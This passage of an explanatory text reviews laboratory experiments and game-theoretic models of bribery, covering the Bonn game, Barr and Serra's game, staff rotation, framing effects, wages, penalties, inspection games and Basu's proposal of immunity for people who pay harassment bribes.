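Changing one rule in either game would reverse its prediction. If Barr and Serra's official could take the 6 and do nothing, avoiding the cost of 5, the official would have 41 instead of 36. The citizen would be left with 28 and so would never make the offer. In the Bonn game, if accepting a transfer committed the official to granting the favour, the official would gain by accepting any transfer of 3 or more. The payer could send 3, and the payer would earn 51 and the official 39, instead of 36 each.

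The predicted bribe also depends on the value of the favour. Barr and Serra mention a game by Lisa Cameron and colleagues in which a larger bribe made the service worth more to the payer, so the equilibrium was the largest bribe the rules allowed. If players care only about money, the predicted bribe can therefore be zero, small or the maximum. A claim that people in an experiment were more or less corrupt than "theory predicts" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the official could take the money and do nothing.

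Barr and Serra accept that their design is a poor model of business corruption, where delays and doubts about delivery often make trust important. Such doubts also affect competition between firms. In the two-firm game with a contract worth 100, a bribe of 20 and no penalty, if the official honours bribes with probability *p* and otherwise picks a winner at random, bribing raises a firm's chance of winning by *p*/2, whatever its rival does. Bribing is therefore a dominant strategy only if *p* is above 40%.

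Officials' reliability varies from place to place. Campos and colleagues (1999) argue in *The impact of corruption on investment* that corruption deters investment less where people who seek favours obtain them. A firm may be able to count on an official it deals with every year, but an official it will never meet again may have no reason to grant the favour it is paying for.

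## Do strangers form corrupt relationships in the laboratory?

Self-interested players would never bribe each other in the Bonn game, because the payer knows the official can keep the money. Abbink and colleagues tested whether real people would do it anyway. They recruited students through posters on the Bonn campus, with law and economics students the largest groups, and seated 18 of them at a time in curtained cubicles. A random draw made each student a payer or an official, and each payer then played 30 rounds with the same anonymous official. Two sessions of each version gave 18 pairs per version and 108 participants in all. Participants earned an average of DM 33 (about €17) for an hour and a half, which was good pay for a student.

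The three versions differed only in the harm a deal could do. In the first, it harmed nobody outside the pair. In the second, each favour took 3 units from each of the other 16 people in the room. The third kept that harm, and each time an official accepted a transfer, both players also faced the 0.3% chance of losing everything.

| Version | Average transfer offered | Rounds with the favour | Range across pairs |
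|---|---|---|---|
| No harm, no penalty | 4.58 | 64.5% | 0% to 100% |
| Harm to others | 4.52 | 65.0% | 13% to 97% |
| Harm and a rare penalty | 2.93 | 43.8% | 0% to 93% |

### Thirty rounds with one partner

In the first two versions, the most common transfer was 6, which leaves both players with 48 if the official grants the favour. Sending less would earn the payer more, but only if the official still granted the favour. Officials usually granted it after a large transfer and withheld it after a small one. Some rejected small transfers, although accepting would have made them richer. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these officials wanted to tell the payer that the offer was too low without seeming to cheat.

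Payers responded to how officials treated them. In the first version, the average payer sent 2.2 units more after receiving the favour than after not receiving it. The difference was 3.3 in the second version and 3.4 in the third. The researchers could not convincingly explain why payers reacted more strongly when bribery harmed other people.

The pairs behind these averages behaved very differently. In one pair in the first version, the payer transferred almost nothing and the official never granted the favour. In two other pairs, the official granted the favour in all 30 rounds. One payer in the second version sent 8.7 units on average, close to the maximum, which gave the official most of the gain. Pairs with larger transfers generally had more favours, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match).

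In the first two versions, bribery increased for about ten rounds and then held steady until the last few, when both transfers and favours fell. That fall suggests many officials had been granting favours partly to keep receiving transfers. Granting a favour costs the official 6, while another transfer of 6 is worth 18 to the official. A selfish official can therefore expect to gain from granting the favour if doing so raises the chance of another transfer by more than about 33 percentage points. The argument that bribery must unravel from round 30 back to round 1 assumes that each player expects the other to reason the same way. If a payer thinks the official might be someone who reciprocates, bribing in the early rounds can make sense, and a selfish official then has a reason to act like someone who reciprocates.

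But self-interest can't be the whole explanation. The two officials who granted the favour every time also did so in round 30, when it cost them 6 units and could bring them nothing.

### Harm to the other pairs

Each deal harmed others by twice what the pair gained, but this harm had no visible effect on how often people completed a deal. Abbink and colleagues concluded that campaigns appealing to officials' consciences may not achieve much.

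That conclusion seems too strong for this comparison. The victims were members of other pairs, who could also bribe. As Barr and Serra point out, participants may have seen little reason to spare people who were probably harming them. During the game, participants could only guess how much harm the other pairs had caused.

The experiment was also quite small. Pairs differed so much within each version that the margin of error on the difference in favour rates is about 20 percentage points, so harm to others could have cut bribery by 10 or 15 points without the researchers detecting it. The neutral wording is a less likely explanation, since Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt (2002) found no significant difference when they described the same game as bribery.

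### A small chance of losing everything

The penalty reduced both transfers and favours by about a third, even though it was too unlikely to deter a player who cared only about average earnings. A pair that exchanged a bribe in every round had an 8.6% chance of losing everything at some point. If all the other pairs were honest, a player who completed the deal every time would have a 91.4% chance of earning 1,440 units, for an expected 1,316. An honest player would earn 1,080.

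The penalty seems to have worked mainly by preventing some relationships from forming. In six of the 18 pairs, the official granted the favour in no more than two of the 30 rounds, compared with only two of the 36 pairs without the penalty. But eight pairs still exchanged favours in at least 70% of rounds, compared with ten in the first version and eleven in the second. Officials also rejected more transfers, including some of 6 or more, where the most likely motive was to avoid the lottery. The difference between the second and third versions was statistically significant but only about as large as the margin of error, so its size is quite uncertain.

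Most participants tended to underestimate the danger. After the game, the researchers paid them to estimate the overall chance of disqualification for different numbers of rounds and different risks per round. A 1% risk per round, for example, adds up to 39% over 50 rounds and 63% over 100. Of the 27 participants whose answers were usable, 24 guessed too low more often than too high, and only one did the opposite. Their estimates rose with the risk per round, but not nearly enough with the number of rounds.

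This fits a suggestion by the economist Gebhard Kirchgässner that people take bribes because they underestimate their chance of getting caught. An official who takes a bribe every week may think about the risk of each one and forget that the risks add up. If so, publicizing the cumulative risk, as Abbink and colleagues recommend, could deter bribery. They didn't test whether it would. The participants who underestimated the risk most were no more likely to bribe, but a link would have been hard to detect because each deal depended on two people.

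A much larger experiment also found that bribery depends on how people perceive the risk. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) studied 2,506 participants in nine countries. An investor could bribe a public servant at the expense of a third person, and in some games a monitor could pay 5 points to report the investor. A report had a 50% chance of costing the investor 20 points. Adding a monitor reduced the share of investors who offered a bribe by about 10 percentage points, even though a selfish monitor would never pay to report anyone and so shouldn't change what a selfish investor does.

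Investors who expected the monitor to report them were about 20 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe. Once Alysandratos and colleagues took that expectation into account, the monitor's presence made almost no further difference. Investors' expectations weren't very accurate. They most feared being reported by German monitors, but American monitors reported more. Since the researchers didn't control what investors believed, some investors may have been reluctant to bribe for other reasons and also expected to be reported.

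### New partners every round

In June 1998, the German federal government issued a directive on preventing corruption that called for regular rotation of staff in sensitive posts. Rotation is meant to stop officials from building corrupt relationships with clients. It is expensive, because officials must keep learning new jobs, and nobody had good evidence that it worked.

In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested whether strangers form corrupt relationships. In Bonn, 54 new participants played the version of the game with harm and the rare penalty, but the computer formed new pairs of payers and officials every round. Nobody knew whom they were playing, so a payer couldn't reward or punish a particular official later.

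| | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| **Average transfer offered** | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| **Rounds with the favour** | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| **Extra transfer after a favour** | 3.43 | 1.20 |
| **Average earnings per round** | 29.59 | 32.22 |

(The first column describes the same 18 pairs as before, although Abbink gives their favour rate as 43.3% rather than 43.8%.)

Rotation cut transfers by 44% and favours by 67%. Payers sent nothing in two thirds of the rounds, and the cluster of transfers at 6 almost disappeared. Participants as a group were better off because they did each other less harm, but they still earned less than the 36 per round they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

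Payers offered less, and officials who received a transfer were also less likely to return the favour. Payers made offers in only a third of rounds and officials granted favours in 14.3%, so fewer than half of the offers can have succeeded. A payer who sends 6 earns 48 with the favour and 28 without it, so the bribe is worthwhile only if the chance of receiving the favour is at least 40%. Nine of the 27 payers never received a favour.

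Payers still tended to send more after a favour than after a refusal, even though the next official was probably someone else. They may have been learning how trustworthy officials were in general. Whether bribing is a payer's best choice depends on how officials behave, and a payer who moves from one official to another has to judge that from experience with earlier ones.

The standard theory for a game with a known last round predicts no bribery under either arrangement, so it can't explain the difference. The theory of open-ended relationships explains it better, because in that theory an official delivers to keep the same payer coming back. Abbink's participants had no identifiable partner to return to, so that reason didn't apply to them.

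Real staff rotation is much less drastic than matching strangers in every round. An official who moves every three years might deal with the same firm dozens of times before leaving, and for most of that period another deal would be very likely. Clients can also find out who the new official is and ask about their reputation. Abbink acknowledges that the experiment is an idealization and that it shows the direction of the effect, not its size in a real office.

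Even the direction of rotation's effect is uncertain. *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014) modified Abbink's experiment to test whether the time between rotations matters. The interval made no difference, and there was less bribery without rotation than with it. Rotation clearly reduced bribery in Abbink's game, but the evidence doesn't support treating the two-thirds reduction as typical.

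### Gratitude, greed and friendship

Some of Abbink's officials returned favours to strangers whom they couldn't expect to pay them again. Gratitude is the obvious explanation, but Gneezy and colleagues found that it can be quite weak. In their experiment at the University of California San Diego, two contestants each wrote a joke, and a referee awarded $10 for the better one. Each contestant could send the referee up to $5 along with the joke. Contestants didn't learn who had won the first round until after the second, so referees couldn't use their first decision to attract a larger bribe.

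When referees could keep only the winner's bribe, they chose the contestant who had paid more 86% of the time, and the joke that independent raters preferred won only 57% of the time. When referees kept both bribes whatever they decided, the higher bribe won 64% of the time, not significantly above chance, and the better joke won 90% of the time. Grateful referees would have favoured the more generous contestant in both cases, but most referees seem to have done so only when they earned more by it.

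Gratitude did influence referees when they had no jokes to judge. Those who kept both bribes and only had to name a winner chose whoever paid the higher bribe 94% of the time, though only ten referees took part in this version. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that greed outweighed the discomfort of making a dishonest judgment, which outweighed gratitude. The Bonn game is closer to the version without jokes, because an official who granted the favour didn't have to pretend that a worse candidate was better. It may therefore exaggerate how far gratitude alone would influence an official who has to compare bids or mark exams. But Bonn officials had to give up 6 units to return a favour, whereas a referee who kept both bribes gave up nothing.

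Existing friendships may matter less once money is involved. In *Friend or foe*, Schram, Zheng and Doğan varied the social ties between evaluators and the people they judged. Evaluators favoured people they had closer ties to when bribes were impossible, but favoured those who paid when bribes were possible. People offered much the same bribes whatever their ties to the evaluator.

Another common safeguard is the "four eyes principle", which requires more than one person to approve a decision. The second official is meant to restrain the first, but the two may also encourage each other. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared groups with individuals in China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt, both when paying bribes and when receiving them.

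## What makes players turn down a profitable bribe?

In Verbel's game, about 40% of the students in each role passed up an extra 20 units, although nobody could punish them for taking the money. One explanation is that a bribe has a moral cost, such as guilt about breaking a rule or hurting someone. Economists measure this cost as the smallest sum of money that would persuade a person to put up with the guilt.

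### A moral cost works like a fine

Moral costs are easy to add to the game between two firms competing for a contract. If bribing costs a manager *m* in guilt, it is a dominant strategy exactly when

*b* + *c* + *m* < *V*/2.

With a contract worth 100, a bribe of 20 and no penalty, bribing is the dominant strategy for any manager whose moral cost is below 30. Suppose Firm A's manager has a moral cost of 10 and Firm B's has one of 35.

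| | B stays honest | B bribes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | 50, 50 | 0, 45 |
| **A bribes** | 70, 0 | 20, −5 |

Bribing is still dominant for A, who gets 70 instead of 50 if B is honest and 20 instead of 0 if B bribes. Honesty is now dominant for B, who gets 50 instead of 45 if A is honest and 0 instead of −5 if A bribes. A therefore bribes, B doesn't, and A wins the contract. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because A is better off than if both firms were honest. B's scruples also raise A's payoff from bribing, which would be only 20 if B bribed too.

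Unlike a fine, guilt doesn't depend on getting caught, but it may depend on what the rival does. Suppose a manager would feel 35 units of guilt about cheating an honest rival but only 10 about matching a rival's bribe. The manager prefers honesty if the rival is honest (50 against 45) and bribery if the rival bribes (20 against 0), so neither choice is dominant.

Barr and Serra included moral costs in the theory behind their one-round game between a citizen and an official. Accepting a bribe costs the official 5 units, so an official with a moral cost of 4 accepts only bribes above 9. An official with a moral cost above 15 refuses even the largest allowed bribe of 20. Without moral costs, a completed deal leaves the pair 10 units better off in total. If their moral costs add up to more than 10, no bribe can make both better off.

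An official who refuses every bribe is clearer evidence of a moral objection to bribery than a citizen who offers nothing, because the citizen may expect the official to refuse.

We can explain any refusal after the fact by assuming that the player felt bad about the bribe. This explanation is useful only if it predicts when players will refuse more often, so researchers have changed features of the game that should make a bribe feel better or worse.

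### Harm to bystanders

Barr and Serra ran their game with 195 Oxford students in late 2005. Each session had five citizens, five officials and five "other members of society", who started with 25 units and had no decisions to make. Each completed bribe took 1 unit from every bystander in some sessions and 4 in others. A deal that earned the citizen and official a combined 10 units therefore cost the bystanders either 5 or 20 in total. Barr and Serra also varied the wording. Some participants read about bribes and public officials, and others read about "offers" and "Player B". Officials decided in advance which bribes from 1 to 20 they would accept.

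| Wording and harm | Citizens who offered nothing | Officials who refused every bribe |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral, low harm** | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| **Neutral, high harm** | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| **Bribery, low harm** | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| **Bribery, high harm** | 11 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

With both wordings combined, greater harm raised the share of citizens who offered nothing from 13% to 37%, and the share of officials who refused everything from 7% to 29%. Both increases were statistically significant. But the change among citizens came mostly from the group that faced high harm and read about bribery. With neutral wording, the number who offered nothing rose from one to two.

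In the 30-round Bonn game, by contrast, harm to others had no visible effect, perhaps because the victims could bribe too, unlike Barr and Serra's innocent bystanders. Bonn officials may also have felt they owed a favour to a partner who had just paid them, and this could have outweighed their concern for strangers. In Barr and Serra's game, officials had no history with the citizen and could avoid the obligation by refusing the bribe.

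Wording may explain part of the difference. The Bonn researchers used neutral wording. When Barr and Serra did the same, greater harm hardly changed how many citizens offered a bribe, but it raised the average offer from 6.5 units to about 8.9, perhaps because citizens expected officials to want more compensation for doing greater harm.

There is some evidence that people turn down bribes to protect innocent bystanders, but the effect hasn't appeared reliably across experiments. Barr and Serra mention an experiment by Lisa Cameron and colleagues, with non-student participants, in which increasing the harm to a third party made no difference. Senci (2019), in *Corruption and externalities*, describes the results on harm as mixed.

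Barr and Serra's participants knew exactly how much harm they would do. A driver who bribes an examiner for a licence doesn't know whether anyone will get hurt, and can easily avoid thinking about it. Ahloy, Gilland and Hamman (2024), in *A corruption dilemma*, studied this kind of uncertainty with 152 participants at Florida State University. A successful bribe bought a service worth 12 units, but raised the briber's chance of losing 16 units from 2% to 12% in each of five periods. In one version only the briber suffered the loss, and in another a randomly chosen member of the group lost 16 units too. Bribery was 11.7 percentage points less common when someone else could also lose, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

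Making the risk vague had a larger effect. In a third version, others could again suffer, but participants knew only that the risk was between 5% and 20% for bribers and between 0% and 5% for everyone else. The midpoint of each range was close to the exact figure given in the other versions, yet bribery was 26.5 points more common than when people knew the odds. Ahloy and colleagues suggest that participants persuaded themselves that harm was unlikely. That may be right, but the bribers' own risk was also vague, so some may have been optimistic about their own luck.

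### Calling it a bribe

Small changes in wording can alter how people play a game. Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt describe a prisoner's dilemma in which players cooperated less when researchers called it the "Wall Street Game" than when they called it the "Community Game". Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt expected bribery to be especially sensitive to wording, since most people disapprove of it. They used the version of the 30-round Bonn game that included harm and a rare penalty, and told 18 new pairs that a firm wanted to run a plant that would harm the public. The firm could make a "private payment" to the public official who decided whether to permit the plant.

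The average offer was 2.56 units, compared with 2.93 in the neutral version. Officials granted the favour in 32.4% of rounds instead of 43.3%, and rejected 21.3% of offers instead of 12.0%. All three differences were in the direction of honesty, but none was statistically significant. Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt suggest that the neutral game already resembles bribery so closely that the words add little. The experiment was too small to show that, because with 18 pairs in each version it could have missed even a 20-percentage-point fall in the rate of favours.

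Barr and Serra concluded that the wording of the game affected offers but not acceptance. The share of citizens who offered nothing was 10% in the neutral version and 40% in the version about bribery. The share of officials who refused every bribe rose from 10% to 26%, but this difference was not significant. They thought that students playing citizens consulted their own consciences because they are citizens in real life, while those playing officials were acting a part.

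This explanation may be unnecessary. The wording appeared to affect citizens by 30 points and officials by 16, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference between these effects could be due to chance.

A much larger experiment found a similar effect. Gaggero, Appleton and Song (2018), in *Framing effects on bribery behaviour*, repeated Barr and Serra's game with 801 students in China and Uganda, using the higher level of harm and a slightly more valuable service. In Uganda, the wording about bribery significantly raised both the share of citizens who offered nothing, from 11% to 31%, and the share of officials who refused every bribe, from 5% to 20%. In China, nearly everyone offered and accepted bribes under either wording.

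In *Sensitivity to Corruption* (2014), Hennig-Schmidt and Geng had run the 30-round game in China, with 18 pairs per version. In their experiment the wording did affect officials, who accepted 59% of offers instead of 78%. Firms offered bribes in 35% of rounds instead of 47%, but this difference was not significant. Since the two Chinese experiments gave different results, the country alone can't explain what Gaggero and colleagues found.

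The table below compares officials' refusals in all five experiments. For the 30-round games, it gives the share of offers that officials refused. For the one-round games, it gives the share of officials who refused every possible bribe.

| Experiment | Neutral wording | Bribery wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Bonn, 30 rounds** | 12% | 21% |
| **China, 30 rounds** | 22% | 41% |
| **Oxford, one round** | 10% | 26% |
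| **Uganda, one round** | 5% | 20% |
| **China, one round** | 2% | 4% |

Officials refused more often under the bribery wording every time, though the difference was significant only in Uganda and in the 30-round game in China. The wording also significantly reduced bribe-paying in Oxford and Uganda. The effect of wording has therefore replicated, but its size is hard to predict. At the higher level of harm, the bribery wording raised the share of citizens who offered nothing by 42 percentage points in Oxford and 20 in Uganda, but not at all in China.

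Averages can also hide differences between people. Krajčová and Ortmann (2008), in *Testing Leniency Programs Experimentally*, found that men and women reacted differently to wording about bribery. The wording had a significant effect only when the analysis allowed for this difference.

Ahloy and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Banerjee in which citizens earned an award by working, and an official could withhold it unless they paid a bribe. The split of the award was much the same under neutral and loaded instructions. People may not need the word "bribe" to recognize that it is wrong for an official to take something another person has earned.

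### Pay

Governments sometimes raise officials' salaries hoping to reduce corruption. A well-paid official loses more if dismissed, which works like a larger fine. Higher pay may also make a bribe harder to justify morally, because the official can no longer claim to be underpaid.

The strongest laboratory evidence for this policy comes from *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials’ Corruptibility* (van Veldhuizen, 2012). In Amsterdam, 76 participants played a 25-round version of the Bonn game with a fixed partner and the usual 0.3% chance of losing everything after an accepted bribe. The victim was a charity, which lost €0.30 from a €50 fund each time an official granted a favour. An honest official earned as much as the payer in the low-wage version and more in the high-wage version.

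From round 11 onwards, when participants had experience of the game, low-wage officials accepted 91% of bribes on average and high-wage officials accepted 38%. Over the whole game, the figures were 80% and 44%. The figures for the later rounds come from only 12 low-wage and 15 high-wage officials, since the others received no offers in those rounds, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pay had a weaker effect on the harm officials did. Officials who accepted a bribe could still refuse the favour, and did so about 30% of the time. In the later rounds, high-wage officials who were offered a bribe granted the favour 27 percentage points less often than low-wage officials, a difference of borderline significance. Over the whole game, the difference was 15 points and could easily have been due to chance.

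The risk of losing a larger income explains little of the gap in acceptance. Low-wage officials earned an average of 943 points over the game and high-wage officials earned 1,420, so a 0.3% chance of losing everything reduced their expected earnings by about 3 and 4 points respectively. Nearly all the bribes were larger than that. In a questionnaire after the game, high-wage officials rated the charity's loss the most important factor in their decisions about bribes, while low-wage officials rated it the least important of the three they considered.

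Even so, higher pay seemed to need some monitoring to work. When van Veldhuizen ran the game with 84 more participants and no chance of disqualification, experienced high-wage officials accepted 79% of bribes, compared with 97% for low-wage officials. The high-wage officials also said they cared less about the charity than those in the monitored game had. Van Veldhuizen suggests that even a tiny risk of detection may remind officials that taking bribes is wrong. High-wage officials in the monitored game may also have feared a small risk of losing a large sum, and mentioned the charity because it was a more respectable reason.

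Earlier experiments give less support to the idea that higher pay reduces corruption. *Fair Salaries and the Moral Costs of Corruption* (Abbink, 2002) made officials relatively well or badly paid by varying the wages of the workers whom corrupt decisions harmed, and found no apparent difference in behaviour. Van Veldhuizen argues that officials compare their pay with that of the person offering the bribe, not a third party's. This could explain why the results differ, but a proper test would need to vary both comparisons.

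Van Veldhuizen also reviews an experiment in which higher pay reduced corruption in one type of official but not another, and notes that corruption rose with the official's wage in Jacquemet's game. The fall from 91% to 38% is therefore supported by only one study.

### Character

People in identical situations make different choices, and psychologists have tried to predict who will refuse. Tanner, Linder and Sohn (2022), in *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?*, gave 225 students at a French business school a personality survey. About three weeks later, the students played a version of Barr and Serra's game that was worded in terms of bribery. Of the 76 students playing citizens, 79% offered a bribe, and of the 76 playing officials, 83% were willing to accept one.

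The researchers used two scales to measure whether students treated integrity as a protected value, meaning one that a person refuses to trade for money or anything else. On one, students said whether they agreed, for example, that integrity is a value "that one should not sacrifice, no matter the benefits". On the other, they read descriptions of bribes at work and judged how blameworthy or outrageous it was to offer and accept them.

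Agreement with the principle didn't predict what students did. But officials who reacted more strongly to the stories were less likely to accept a bribe. Citizens were less likely to offer one if they scored highly on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Tanner and colleagues suggest that accepting a bribe threatens people's image of themselves as incorruptible, while people high in Honesty-Humility are less willing to start something dishonest.

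That contrast between the roles is shaky. Only 16 citizens offered nothing and only 13 officials refused everything, so a few different decisions could have changed the result. The link between Honesty-Humility and offering was borderline significant in the main analysis. Without adjustment for other characteristics, the trait correlated slightly more strongly with accepting bribes (−0.19) than with offering them (−0.12). Greed correlated more strongly with accepting (0.30) than either measure of integrity did.

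The general link with Honesty-Humility has better support, because Vranka and Bahník (2018), in *Predictors of Bribe-Taking*, found it in a very different experiment. Their 200 participants in the Czech Republic had to sort 100 moving shapes by colour. About a fifth of the shapes carried a number from 10 to 300, and participants could earn that many points by sorting by shape instead. A charity lost 200 points for each object they put in the wrong colour category. The instructions didn't mention bribery or ask participants to imagine being an official, but those who took the money knew they were breaking the rules of their job.

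Participants took a bribe 15.1% of the time when doing so harmed the charity. Those with higher Honesty-Humility scores took fewer of these bribes, but the correlation was only −0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation between people. None of the other five personality traits in the survey was significantly related to how much participants earned. Tanner and colleagues recommend that companies consider moral values when they fill posts that attract bribes. But with links this weak, a personality test would reject many honest candidates and accept many corrupt ones.

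### Whether conscience has a price

A large enough contract can outweigh an ordinary moral cost, but not a protected value. Firm B's manager, who has a moral cost of 35, stays honest when the contract is worth 100. If the contract is worth 200, bribing raises the firm's expected winnings by 100, while the bribe and the moral cost total 55, so bribing becomes a dominant strategy. A manager who holds integrity as a protected value won't trade it for any sum, so for that manager bribing is never dominant.

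In some results, players seem to refuse to trade rather than ask for more. In Barr and Serra's game, greater harm made more officials refuse every bribe but barely raised the average minimum that the others would accept, which was 7.4 units when harm was low and 7.7 when it was high. Gaggero and colleagues found the same pattern in Uganda, where wording changed how many officials would take a bribe but not how much those officials wanted. These averages may be misleading, because if the officials with the strongest scruples drop out, those who remain could each want more while their average stays about the same.

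Vranka and Bahník found more direct evidence that refusal depends on the size of the bribe, since their participants were more likely to take larger bribes. Most still refused even the largest, though the stakes were very low. Participants had only a 1-in-13 chance of receiving their earnings, so a bribe of 300 points was worth about 9 US cents on average.

Decision times suggest that many of those who refused were tempted. Participants took longer to decide when the bribe was larger, even if they never took a bribe that would harm the charity.

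## How do penalties and reporting rules change the game?

Conscience stops some people from taking bribes. Governments try to deter the rest with fines and prison, which work only if someone may discover the bribe. In the Bonn game, the researchers fixed the chance of discovery at 0.3%, but real inspectors choose when to look, and their choice may depend on how much bribery they expect to find.

### The inspection game

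Suppose an official can take a bribe worth 10, and an inspector can check the official's work at a cost of 5. If the inspector catches a bribe, the official pays a fine of 40 and the inspector earns a reward of 20. The official's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Official takes the bribe** | −30, 15 | 10, 0 |
| **Official stays honest** | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

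Neither player has a dominant strategy. The official wants to take the bribe only if nobody checks, and the inspector wants to check only if the official takes it. In every cell of the payoff table, one of them would gain by switching, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to act unpredictably.

If the official takes the bribe with probability *s*, checking earns the inspector 20*s* − 5 on average, which is zero when *s* is 25%. The inspector would always check if bribery were more common than that and never check if it were rarer. Similarly, if the inspector checks with probability *c*, the bribe is worth 10 − 40*c* to the official on average, which is zero when *c* is 25%. In equilibrium, the official therefore takes the bribe 25% of the time, and the inspector checks 25% of the time.

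If the fine doubles to 80, the bribe is worth 10 − 80*c*, and inspections fall by half to 12.5%, the rate at which the official is indifferent. The inspector's payoffs haven't changed, so the official still takes the bribe 25% of the time. If the inspector's reward doubled to 40 instead, bribery would halve and inspections would stay at 25%.

This result is usually credited to George Tsebelis, who published it in 1989. Spengler (2014) explains in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* that Tsebelis was extending Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, which treats the chance of detection as fixed. If that chance is fixed, a larger fine always makes crime less attractive.

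### When larger fines deter

Tsebelis's result holds only if the fine is larger than the bribe. With a bribe of 10 and a fine of 8, taking the bribe is a dominant strategy, because the official still gains 2 when caught. Raising the fine to 12 would cut bribery from 100% to 25%, but raising it further would not reduce bribery any more.

The inspector must also be free to check less often. If the law requires checks on 20% of files, a fine of 40 costs a corrupt official 8 on average, which is less than the bribe is worth, while a fine of 80 costs 16 and makes honesty the better choice. The inspector's pay matters too. If inspectors keep half of every fine, doubling the fine also doubles their reward, and bribery falls to 12.5%.

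Even when these conditions hold, people may not outguess each other as well as the theory assumes. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the theory on theft with 196 participants in Leipzig. Half the participants could steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each of the others could pay 5 points to check on a potential thief and earn 10 for catching a theft. The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for another 15, and half the sessions began with the higher fine.

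In theory, the higher fine should have left the theft rate at 50% and cut inspections from 83% to 20%. Instead, both fell, and the effect on theft was larger. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not perfectly strategic. Punishment may deter less over several years, since an agency that rarely finds anything has time to notice and cut back its inspections.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found that fines deterred people in an inspection game. But standard theory predicts deterrence in that version of the game, so the result isn't evidence against Tsebelis.

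### Whom to fine

Spengler's model suggests that fining the client who pays a bribe and fining the official who takes it can have opposite effects. The model adds the client to the inspection game as a player who decides whether to pay. If the client pays, the official either grants the favour or keeps the money and does nothing.

Suppose the favour is worth 100 to the client, the bribe costs 20, and granting the favour earns the official 10 in goodwill. If the inspector checks, the client is fined 40 for paying and the official is fined 40 for granting the favour. In the equilibrium where all three act unpredictably, the inspector checks 25% of the time, because the official's expected fine then equals the goodwill. The bribe and the expected fine cost the client 30 in total, so the official must grant the favour 30% of the time for the client to break even.

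Doubling the client's fine raises the client's expected cost to 40. The inspector still checks 25% of the time, because that rate depends on the official's payoffs. Clients will therefore pay only if officials grant the favour 40% of the time. Clients offer fewer bribes in the new equilibrium, but Spengler shows that the number of completed deals rises.

Doubling the official's fine for granting the favour has the opposite effect. Inspections fall to 12.5%, the client's expected cost falls to 25, and officials grant the favour only 25% of the time. Clients offer more bribes, but fewer of them succeed. Spengler therefore recommends harsh penalties for officials who grant favours and light ones for people who pay bribes. This advice relies on the client, official and inspector each anticipating what the others will do, and Spengler's own pilot experiment had mixed results.

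### Basu's proposal

An outside monitor, like the one in the nine-country experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues, can report only the bribes it learns about. The payer always knows about the bribe, but usually has good reason to keep quiet. When Basu was writing in 2011, India's Prevention of Corruption Act of 1988 punished both givers and takers with six months to five years in prison. The act exempted payers who gave evidence, but a court had limited the exemption to people who paid unwillingly and in order to trap the official.

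Basu argued that equal punishment makes the payer and the official partners in crime. He proposed full immunity for anyone who pays a harassment bribe. The official would pay double the fine, so that the total punishment stayed the same, and would have to return the bribe. After receiving the service, the payer would gain by exposing the official, and might prepare for this by secretly taking a photo or noting the serial numbers of the banknotes. An official who foresaw this wouldn't ask for a bribe. Basu stressed that both sides must know the rule in advance, because a later pardon can't deter a bribe that has already been paid.

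Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, turned the proposal into a laboratory game. If the official provides a service without asking for a bribe, the official and the citizen each get 500 rupees. The official can instead demand a bribe of up to 200 rupees. If the citizen refuses to pay, the citizen gets 50 and the official gets 450.

After paying a bribe, a citizen can report it or keep quiet. The authorities have a 40% chance of proving the bribe if the citizen reports it and a 5% chance otherwise. Without proof, the official gets 450 plus the bribe and the citizen gets 450 minus the bribe. With proof, the official returns the bribe, pays a fine and ends up with 200. The citizen also ends up with 200 if the law punishes both parties, but with 450 under one-sided liability, which punishes only the official.

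The table gives average payoffs for a demand of 200, with the citizen's first.

| | Citizen pays quietly | Citizen pays and reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Both liable** | 247.5, 627.5 | 230, 470 |
| **Only the official liable** | 260, 627.5 | 330, 470 |

The last decision is whether to report. If both parties are liable, reporting costs the citizen 17.5 rupees on average, so a self-interested citizen keeps quiet. The official can then expect 627.5 from demanding the bribe and 500 from honesty, and so demands it. If only the official is liable, reporting gains the citizen 70. The official then expects only 470 from demanding the bribe, and so stays honest. The official's payoffs for each outcome are the same under both laws, so the citizen's immunity deters the bribe only by changing whether the citizen reports.

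Immunity also works only if enough reports lead to punishment. The researchers set the share of reports that led to punishment at 40% because the rate in India was about that or slightly lower. If it were below a third, an official could profitably demand 200 rupees even if every citizen reported. Basu's doubled fine would lower that threshold to about 21%, but the researchers left it out to measure the effect of immunity alone.

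### Objections to immunity

The economist Jean Drèze (2011) soon criticized the proposal in *The bribing game*, an article in the *Indian Express*. He pointed out that Basu hadn't explained how the law would distinguish harassment bribes from other bribes. According to Abbink and colleagues, Drèze also argued that immunity would make paying bribes morally acceptable, that refunds would be hard to arrange, and that citizens would not report officials who might stay in office and harass them again.

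Basu anticipated the worry that immunity would make more people willing to pay. He thought this wouldn't matter, because a bribe needs two willing parties and the official would no longer be willing. His argument depends on a credible threat to report. If citizens pay more readily but seldom report, immunity could increase bribery.

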